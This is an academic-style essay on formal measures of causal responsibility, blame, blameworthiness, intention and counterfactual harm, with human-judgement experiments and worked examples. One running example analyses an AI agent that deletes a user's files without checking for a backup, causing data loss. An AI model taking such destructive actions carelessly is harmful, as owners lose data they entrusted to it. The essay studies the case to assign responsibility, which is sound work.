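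A firing squad example shows how much responsibility and blame can differ. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner and he dies. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

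Responsibility depends on the true situation and blame depends on the agent's beliefs, so the two measures can take opposite extremes. If the man with the live bullets was certain that he had blanks, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0. If another man had blanks but was certain that he had the live bullets, his responsibility is 0 and his blame is 1.

### Three epistemic states

If blame depends on what the agent actually believed, ignorance is a complete excuse. In Chockler and Halpern's example of a patient killed by a drug's side effect, the doctor did not consider any situation in which the drug kills, so the doctor's degree of blame is 0.

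A lawyer might reply that the drug's danger to people with high blood pressure is well documented, and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so. One can also assess blame using the doctor's beliefs after the death. The doctor may still think something else killed the patient, but will now consider the drug a more likely cause, so the degree of blame will probably be higher than it was relative to the doctor's beliefs before treatment. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these three epistemic states as relevant to responsibility.

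Another of their examples shows how much learning the outcome alone can change the result. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises the chance that his neighbour Glenn will catch a cold from 20% to 30%. In a simple model, 20% of people would catch the cold anyway, 10% catch it only because of the spray, and 70% are immune. Before anyone falls ill, the probability that the spray will be responsible for a cold is 0.1. Once Glenn has a cold, he can't be among the immune 70%, so the probability that the spray is responsible rises to 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. If a cold costs Glenn $300, the expected damage from spraying is $30 before he falls ill and $100 after.

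The formula works with any of these epistemic states, but it does not determine which one to use. To apply the "should have known" standard, someone must decide how much checking was reasonable. The causal model does not settle that question, and lawyers argue about it in court.

### The deleted files

In the file-deletion example, the loss depends on the deletion once "the purge job destroys the files" is held at its actual value of 0. This requires no changes, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. But the modeller may rule out the combination "job scheduled, files kept, no purge", because a working job would have destroyed the files. Making the deletion decisive then requires one change, taking the job off the schedule, so the agent's degree falls to 1/2. In both cases the missing backup has a degree of 1 and the purge job has a degree of 0.

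Only the two situations without a backup contribute to the agent's blame, and the agent gave each a probability of 0.05. The degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1 without the restriction and 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075 with it.

| Measure of the agent's deletion | No restriction | "Job scheduled, files kept, no purge" disallowed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility in the actual case | 1 | 1/2 |
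| Blame, given what the agent believed | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Blame, if it had checked and found no backup | 1 | 0.75 |

The agent's beliefs after the loss give the same values as the last row, because the loss reveals that there was no backup.

Blame depends only on the agent's beliefs before acting, so it is 0.1 whether or not the job was scheduled. A careless deletion also scores 0.1 if there was a backup and the owner lost nothing. The choice between the second and third rows matters more, because the agent's blame is ten times as high if one decides that it should have looked for a backup first.

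### Tests against human judgement

Chockler and Halpern suggest judging their definitions partly by how well they capture people's intuitions, and psychologists have tested this. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people to judge players in an imaginary game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one success, and some had mixed rules. The participants saw nine sets of team results and used a sliding scale to rate how responsible player A was for each result.

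In one set, the team's rule stayed the same while A's distance from being decisive varied:

| Changes needed to make A decisive | 1/(k + 1) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 48 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 82 |
| 0 | 1 | 90 |

The ratings rise in the order the formula predicts, and people clearly held A responsible in the first two cases, where A would have no responsibility under the but-for test. But whether A is decisive makes a large difference to the ratings, while the difference between one change and two is small. Over all the results, the formula correlated with the ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.74 for a plain but-for model. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.97 for these teams, so the experiment had little power to separate them.

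*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), an earlier study, provides better evidence for counting changes. It used teams whose members had different roles. In one task, C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Suppose that A fails and the team loses. If only C succeeded, changing D's result is enough to make A decisive, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If only B succeeded, C and D must change to success and B to failure, so A's degree is 1/4. Three players failed in each case, so a rule that divided the blame equally among those who failed would blame A equally in both. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded, as the formula predicts.

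The same task also produced a result that the formula does not explain. When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although each player was two changes away from being decisive. A becomes decisive in only one way, if C and D succeed, while C becomes decisive in two, if D succeeds along with either A or B. Zultan and colleagues therefore extended the model to account for the number of ways a player could become decisive, as well as the number of changes each way requires.

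Lagnado and colleagues later proposed a broader explanation based on criticality, which is how important a player seems for the team's success before anyone has played. A player whose success is necessary is fully critical, while players who can replace one another share the criticality. In two of the results, A had the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, but the mean rating was 25 when A was less critical and 66 when A was more critical. People sometimes gave more responsibility to a player who was not decisive than to one who was. For example, when everyone in a team of four failed, A received more responsibility if all four had been needed than if a single success would have been enough, although the formula gives 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

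Combining criticality with 1/(k + 1) raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.77 to 0.90. But combining criticality with the plain but-for model gave a correlation of 0.89, so most of the improvement came from criticality and very little from counting changes.

*Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, by Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, used committee votes, a test closer to Chockler and Halpern's own example. It varied committee size, the number of votes needed to pass a policy, the members' parties and how they voted. This produced 170 situations, and 208 people rated individual members' responsibility. Ratings rose as a vote came closer to being decisive, but a regression on closeness and criticality explained only 33% of the variation in the average ratings. Adding how expected each vote was and whether the policy passed raised this to 62%. People held members more responsible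 for voting against their party or against most of the committee.

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, report an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, situations and judgements. It appears to use the same data, so it isn't an independent replication. They also ran a separate experiment in which 40 people rated how important and how surprising votes were. Closeness to being decisive correlated with rated importance at 0.88, and adding the number of votes that contributed to the result raised this to 0.92.

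Chockler and Halpern noticed a weakness in their measure. It gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although each of the 100 might say that others were responsible too. In their experiment, Langenhoff and colleagues compared a member whose single vote passed a policy that needed only one with a member of a unanimous committee whose five votes were all needed. Both votes were decisive, so the measure gives both a degree of 1, but participants rated the lone vote about 22 points more important on a 100-point scale.

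Surprise matters because an unexpected action can reveal something about the person. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) found in *Lucky or clever?* that an unexpected action can bring more or less credit, depending on whether it suggests that the person will do well or badly in future. In experiments with morally charged policies, Langenhoff and colleagues found that importance had more influence on judgements of responsibility, and surprise had more influence on judgements of wrongfulness. Closeness to being decisive is therefore a poor guide to whether people will think an action was wrong.

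Chockler wrote in 2016 that the measure captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The experiments also test only the degree of responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues chose teams whose members shared the same knowledge and intentions, so their results cannot show whether the degree of blame matches human judgement when agents have different beliefs.

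### Intention and alternatives

Both definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, but the degree of blame still reflects intention a little, because people can't intend an outcome they consider impossible. If a child pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father, the child's degree of responsibility is 1. But if he had no idea that this could happen, his degree of blame is 0, and he clearly did not intend the death. Once an agent considers an outcome possible, the definition does not distinguish between wanting it, accepting it as a side effect and trying to avoid it. Chockler and Halpern say that a proper account of intention would need a more detailed model of motivation and preferences.

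In the file-deletion example, omitting alternatives means that the agent's blame is 0.1 whether it could easily have copied the files elsewhere first or had to delete them at once to keep the server running. Half of that 0.1 comes from the case where the purge job would have destroyed the files anyway, so leaving them alone would have reduced the probability of loss only from 0.1 to 0.05.

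## Blame, intention and harm as comparisons with other available actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, unlike Chockler and Halpern, define blameworthiness by comparing the actions available to the agent. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is the amount by which its action raises the probability of that outcome compared with another available action, reduced if the other action would have cost more.

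### Degree of blameworthiness

To the probabilities in the agent's epistemic state, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function, which gives a number to each way things could turn out, according to how much the agent values it. To compare an action a with an alternative a′, one first finds the rise in the outcome's probability:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if the agent does a) − Pr(outcome if it does a′))

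The alternative may cost the agent time, effort or safety. The modeller chooses which variables count as costs, and the cost of an action, c(a), is the utility that the agent expects to lose through the action's effect on those variables. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is:

δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any available alternative gives.

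The constant N must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost of an alternative reduces blame for not taking it. Suppose Bob can save Tom only by dying himself, and he does nothing, so Tom dies. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ = 1, but few people would blame him. If dying has a cost of 99 and doing nothing has a cost of 0, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.01 with N = 100 and 0.901 with N = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. Choosing N therefore requires a moral judgement about how far cost excuses an agent.

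Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five of them die anyway, and the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull the lever is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because no available action would have made them less likely. If pulling the lever has no cost, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the choice of outcome to a prosecutor's decision about what to charge a defendant with.

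As with the degree of blame, the probabilities can be the agent's own or the ones it should have had. The calculation uses only what someone could have believed before the action, so an agent can do it before acting. It also doesn't require a search for contingencies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on such forward-looking measures. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an action is largely by what the agent believed, while their judgements about punishment also depend on what the action caused.

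However, a reliable backup that would have caused the same outcome can remove all blameworthiness. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that if he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If the probability distribution makes Black's success certain, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he intended to kill. The same reasoning can excuse every member of a group if each expects the others to bring about the outcome anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the result for Jones but reply that nobody can really be certain of such a backup. This uncertainty makes the degree positive, but it can still be tiny for a deliberate murder.

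### Blameworthiness for the deleted files

In the file-deletion example, if deleting the files and leaving them alone cost the same, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, half its degree of blame. If leaving the files alone costs 2 more than deleting them, perhaps because the disk stays nearly full, the degree of blameworthiness with N = 10 falls to 0.05 × 8/10 = 0.04.

The agent could also have copied the files to a safe place before deleting them, reducing the probability of loss to 0. If copying costs nothing extra, the degree of blameworthiness rises to 0.1. If it costs 5 more, copying gives 0.1 × 5/10 = 0.05, which is still higher than the 0.04 from leaving the files alone. Because the definition takes the highest value, adding an alternative to the model can never lower the score. A modeller who overlooks copying may therefore underestimate the agent's blameworthiness.

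*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the measure to systems where people and AI make decisions together, and assesses each party by what it could be expected to know. It also defines a discounted version that lowers the blameworthiness of an action that made the system more efficient. This discount would favour the quick deletion over the careful copy, so its size matters.

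### Intention

An agent with a high degree of blameworthiness for an outcome may not have wanted it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in terms of the outcomes that gave the agent its reason to act. They fix an outcome at the value the action would give it and check whether some other action then becomes at least as good for the agent. If so, the agent intended to affect that outcome. Sometimes they must fix a set of several outcomes together, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

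In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each death has a utility of −1, so pulling the lever gives −1 and doing nothing gives −5. If the five people would survive whatever the agent did, doing nothing would give 0, and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever. An agent that pulls the lever therefore intends to save them. If only the man's death were certain whatever the agent did, doing nothing would give −6 and pulling the lever would still be better, so his death is a side effect.

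In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever less acceptable in this case. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping, holding the collision fixed is enough to make doing nothing as good as pulling the lever. The agent therefore intended to hit the man. It did not intend to kill him, because holding only his death fixed would not stop the trolley. But if a single variable covers both the collision and the death, the agent intended the death as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

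A further condition is that an agent intends only the best of the results it considered possible. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives one compares. Suppose someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to this person, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George then has a utility of 9, and saving Tom and Jim has a utility of 8.5. Compared only with doing nothing, saving George shows an intention to save him. If the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim, it also shows an intention to protect the shoes. Similarly, suppose an agent deletes files without copying them. It intended to free disk space if the alternative was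 to leave them alone, and to save time if the alternative was to copy them first, but it did not intend the loss of the files in either case.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not combine intention and blameworthiness into one score because they think it is unclear how to. They also acknowledge that agents don't "have" complete probabilities and utilities. To apply their definition of intention or blameworthiness to an agent built on a language model, someone would first have to estimate its probabilities and utilities from its behaviour.

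### Counterfactual harm

The definition of blameworthiness does not require the outcome to be bad. If Bob could have shot Tom but did nothing, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's survival is 1. A theory of harm provides a standard for judging which outcomes are bad, and can also distinguish between actions that are equally likely to lead to a bad outcome.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but the paper says that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated.

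To capture this preference, they compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, in this case no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The expectation averages over whatever remains uncertain about the default outcome once the actual outcome is known. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm before treatment is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Benefit uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments gain 0.3, Treatment 1 from a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 from a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Blameworthiness for a death is the same for both treatments because it depends only on the overall probability of death.

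An agent can take this difference into account by maximising utility − λ × harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. Richens and colleagues contrast this with avoiding risk, using the example of an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. The investment will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return $80 to her, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises the variance of her return never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, multiplies her stake by 20 when λ is below about 12 and makes the trade when λ is higher.

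### Why outcome data are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that no "factual" objective can replace the harm penalty in every environment. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as rewards in reinforcement learning normally do. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Suppose there are two actions besides the default, and the choice of action alone doesn't settle which result the user prefers. Then for any factual objective, how outcomes arise can change so that maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. Maximising utility − λ × harm never leads to a strictly harmful action for any λ above 0.

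For example, a developer could teach an agent to prefer Treatment 1 by adding a penalty for deaths after Treatment 2. Now suppose the treatments swap effects, so that Treatment 1 kills 20% of patients. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so retraining does not change the agent's preference, and the penalty now steers it towards the more harmful treatment.

The theorem shows that such a change exists but does not show that an agent is likely to encounter one. The harm-averse agent avoids the error only if it has the correct causal model of the new environment, which it cannot learn from outcome data alone. The theorem is also unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks only outcomes matter, since on that view the treatments are equally good.

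Richens and colleagues explored how much difference a harm penalty might make in practice, using a published model of how symptoms respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100 and a dose of zero as the default, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could reduce expected harm by 50% with a 0.2% loss of average effect, or by 90% with a 2% loss. These figures were calculated from the model rather than observed in patients. They depend on its assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which researchers cannot check with a trial that gives each patient one dose.

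### The causal analysis of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. This is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: The person's actual utility is below the default.
- H2: The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one, where "caused" has the meaning of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

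H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been. But if Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, the default is not having them, so Batman did not harm him. The case of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter has the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues say the customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

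A third condition, H3, defines strict harm by requiring that the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the other car 0. If we hold "hits the other car" at its actual value of "no" and remove the steering, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. But without the steering, the car would in fact have hit the other car and his utility would have been 0, so the steering did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have driven around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is about which actions were available, just as the agent's blameworthiness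 for the deleted files depends on whether the model includes copying them.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome, minus the actual utility. They then recalculate the harm of the two treatments, taking recovery as the default and treating the two treatments' effects and the untreated course of the disease as independent. Treatment 2 caused every death that followed its fatal effect, including the deaths of patients whom the disease would have killed, because it preempted the disease. Treatment 1 also causes harm when the patient dies but Treatment 2 would have worked. The same method gives a large harm for withholding treatment:

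| Choice | Recovery rate | Expected harm, Richens and colleagues | Expected harm, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46 |

Both approaches favour Treatment 1. The first compares a treatment's effect on the patient with leaving the patient untreated. The second also counts missed chances to do better, whether or not the doctor could have known which treatment would work.

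### When the purge job would have destroyed the files anyway

In the actual case of the file-deletion example, there was no backup and the purge job was scheduled. Suppose keeping the files has a utility of 1 and losing them has a utility of 0. If the default action is to leave the files alone, the basic definition of counterfactual harm gives a harm of 0, because the job would have destroyed them that night anyway. The causal analysis gives a harm of 1 if the default utility is 1, because the deletion was an actual cause of the loss. The deletion also counts as strict harm, because leaving the files alone would have led to an equally bad outcome, not a worse one.

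For such cases, Richens and colleagues have a second version of their definition that includes only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Excluding the path through the purge job makes the harm 1 again. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can choose the paths to get a particular result. Richens and colleagues reply that "harm" is ambiguous and that both results can be right. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. The two examples have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft and all the effects of the shooting.

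They also give a counterexample to the causal analysis. A soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will kill him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier lives if the first sharpshooter is held fixed at "does not shoot" and the officer attempts the rescue. The causal analysis therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although no action open to the officer could have saved him.

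The counterexample is awkward for both sides because it has essentially the same structure as the deleted files. The soldier dies if the officer stays on the bank or the first sharpshooter shoots, and the first sharpshooter shoots only if the officer does not stay there. The deletion corresponds to staying on the bank, and the purge job to the first sharpshooter. As with Suzy and the bodyguard, anyone who wants to say that the agent did harm and the officer did not must base the distinction on something other than the equations. Richens and colleagues base it entirely on the choice of paths.

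### The choice of default

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action, because the default action itself can then never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines in giving a drug and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to it, the doctor harmed the patient, but a default of "follow the guidelines" gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a baseline for a particular question, not a standard of good conduct. For example, if the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, the baseline is giving no drug. If it is whether a doctor harmed a patient through neglect, the baseline is the treatment the doctor had a duty to give.

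Beckers and colleagues also point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so would be preferable to one who gives Treatment 2. This is a fair objection to minimising harm alone. But under the objective that Richens and colleagues propose, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent withholds treatment only if λ is greater than 3. This threshold is far below the λ of 100 in their drug calculation, although no single λ suits every scale of utility.

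Default utilities also have difficulties. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some of it, and Eve then gives him the same amount, so he has $1 again. If $1 is his default, H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. PocketOS, whose data the hosting company restored, would also count as unharmed if the outcome variable recorded only whether PocketOS had its data in the end.

The choice of default utility can also change whether deleting the files counts as harm. If the owner set up the purge job to get rid of them, it is reasonable to set the default utility at 0 whenever the job is scheduled, and under that default the deletion did no harm.

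| Measure of harm from the deletion | Actual case | Expected before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with leaving the files, all effects | 0 | 0.05 |
| Compared with leaving the files, ignoring the effect on the purge job | 1 | 0.1 |
| Causal analysis, default is keeping the files | 1 | 0.1 |
| Causal analysis, default is losing them if the job is scheduled | 0 | 0.05 |

The expected values match the agent's blameworthiness relative to leaving the files (0.05) and its degree of blame (0.1). They match because deleting never saves the files, so there is no benefit to subtract from the harm.

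An expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* restates the objections to default actions but does not answer the examples of the drowning soldier or the repaid theft. It does respond to the complaint that the definition is too hard to compute for models like the one of drug doses. Beckers and colleagues prove that computing the amount of harm is intractable in the worst case, but argue that most models will be small and that the but-for test, which takes much less computation, will often be enough. The but-for test fails for a scheduled purge job, so it does not help in that case.

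Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1, death, to 6, a full cure without side effects, and invent the following results:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
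| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics help at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least half compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever the new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which the same rule counts as worse than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers expected utility, and all three options have the same expected utility.

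This is a strong argument against comparing each new option with the current one. It does not affect an agent that keeps one default and maximises utility − λ × harm, because each option then gets a single score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle. Their alternative also no longer distinguishes between the two treatments with the same recovery rate, which was the reason for measuring counterfactual harm.

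Li, Wu and Shi (2026) turn the idea into a training method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that an action gives an individual a worse result than a reference action would. They then subtract a multiple of it from the reward and run a standard learning algorithm. In their introductory example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery only at the first stage gives 29 and halves the harm rate to one-quarter.

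The harm rate is hard to estimate because nobody sees the same patient under both actions. In the version based on normal distributions, it depends on ρ, the correlation between a patient's results under the two actions, and the data do not determine ρ. Suppose one action is better by 1 on average and each result has a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then about 1% if ρ = 0.9, 24% if ρ = 0 and 30% if ρ = −0.9, although the observed data would look the same in all three cases. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

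## Responsibility as causing what one believed one could avoid

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends only on the facts, while the degrees of blame and blameworthiness depend on what the agent believed. On another view, responsibility for an outcome depends on both. The agent's action must actually have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees developed an influential formal version of this view, and Sander Beckers later revised their version with AI systems in mind.

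### Causing an outcome when one had a reasonable alternative

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) set three conditions for a person's responsibility for an outcome: the person chose autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They describe the situation as a game in which each player picks a strategy and the combination of strategies determines the outcome.

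The causal condition uses the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome but would not guarantee it without that event. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. None of them passes the but-for test, but any two form a sufficient set that needs both members, so each of the three is a cause of the rescue.

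A person can have a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise without being able to prevent the outcome. For example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire, which is enough to make him responsible. Braham and van Hees measure this opportunity with a strategy's "avoidance potential". They consider the strategies that the other players might rationally choose, and count the combinations in which the person's own strategy is not a causal factor.

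The alternative must also be one that others could reasonably demand. A driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker contributes to the bank robbery the carjacker then uses it for, but nobody could expect him to resist. Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to determine which alternatives are reasonable, and the choice of theory can determine who is responsible. In an example from Philip Pettit, three workers vote on whether a danger at work is serious, whether a safety device would be effective and whether the pay cut to fund it is bearable. Each worker votes no on a different question and so opposes the pay cut, yet every question passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead. Pettit concludes that none of the three is responsible. Braham and van Hees's account gives the same result if voting against one's honest opinion is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, all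 three are responsible, because each could have voted no on everything.

### The counterfactual NESS test

The game framework has trouble with conditional strategies. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim in the morning, and a second plans to shoot in the afternoon only if the first has not used the poison. The second assassin never fires, but his strategy guarantees the death by itself, so the NESS test counts it as a cause. Braham and van Hees admit that this is counterintuitive.

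A structural causal model has separate variables for the poisoning and the shooting, which removes the difficulty. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates Wright's test into such models and adds a further condition. The resulting test has four steps:

1. A set of actual values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation then produces it, whatever values the other variables take.
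2. An event is a direct cause if it belongs to a sufficient set and the rest of that set is not sufficient.
3. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome. The variables in the chain form a path.
4. An event is a counterfactual NESS cause if, in addition, its variable could have taken another value that would not have led to the same outcome along that path, or along a shorter path made only of variables from it.

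Without the fourth step, the test would count some non-causes as causes. Suppose Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Because Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, so the bottle is still intact when Billy's rock reaches it and breaks it. Each link is a direct cause, so by the third step Suzy broke the bottle by not throwing. The fourth step rules this out because, if she had thrown, the bottle would have broken along a shorter path, from her throw to her rock's hit to the break, and all of those variables are already on the longer path through Billy's rock. When Suzy does throw, the alternative path runs through Billy's rock, which is not on her path, so her throw is a cause.

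In the file-deletion example, the deletion and the missing backup together guarantee the loss, whatever the purge job does. The missing backup alone does not guarantee it, so the deletion is a direct cause. If the agent had left the files alone, the loss would have happened through the purge job, which is not on the direct path from deletion to loss. The deletion therefore also passes the fourth step. Leaving the files alone would not have been a cause, for the same reason that Suzy's failure to throw would not have been one.

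This test clears the loader in both versions of the prisoner's story. It also handles a case that Rosenberg and Glymour raised against Halpern. A gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. The victim would have lived if the leader had done nothing, but would still have died if any one follower had held back. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, only the leader is a cause, whereas under the counterfactual NESS test everyone who shot is a cause, which is the better answer if responsibility requires causation.

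### What the agent must have believed

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers uses this test as the causal condition. He wants a definition that people can apply to AI systems' decisions and that the systems can use when making them. He compares two existing ideas for the belief condition. In his restatement of Braham and van Hees, the agent must believe that another action was less likely to *cause* the outcome. In the one based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blameworthiness, the agent must believe that another action would have made the outcome itself less likely. Beckers argues that neither is enough alone.

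His argument against the first uses a bomb with three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if switch 1 alone is on, the second works if switch 2 alone is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin controls switch 2 and believes there is a 0.6 chance that the first assassin will turn on switch 1.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Working detonators | Does the second assassin's choice cause an explosion? |
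|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0.4) | On | Second | Yes |
| On (0.6) | On | Third | No |
| Off (0.4) | Off | None | No explosion |
| On (0.6) | Off | First and third | Yes |

The second assassin turns on switch 2, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance that he causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin is plainly responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely, but a condition based only on his chance of causing it would excuse him.

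The argument depends on the last row. In that row, leaving switch 2 off counts as a cause because it lets the first detonator work, although the third would have set off the bomb anyway. Beckers shows that the NESS test, his own test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition (if parts of causes count as causes) all give this result. A reader who finds it odd that leaving a switch off could cause the explosion can reject this premise. Under the but-for test, the chance of causing the explosion is 0.4 with the switch on and 0 with it off, so the two conditions no longer conflict.

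The second argument is that a pure probability test excuses every member of a firing squad if each is certain that the others will shoot. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome and uses the probability of causing it to break ties. An agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome and, by its own probabilities, some alternative action met one of two descriptions:

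- The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have been less likely to cause it.

He also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. One first finds the actions that make the outcome least likely and, among those, the action least likely to cause it. The agent's actual action is then compared with that one:

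degree = rise in the outcome's probability + α × max(0, rise in the probability of causing it)

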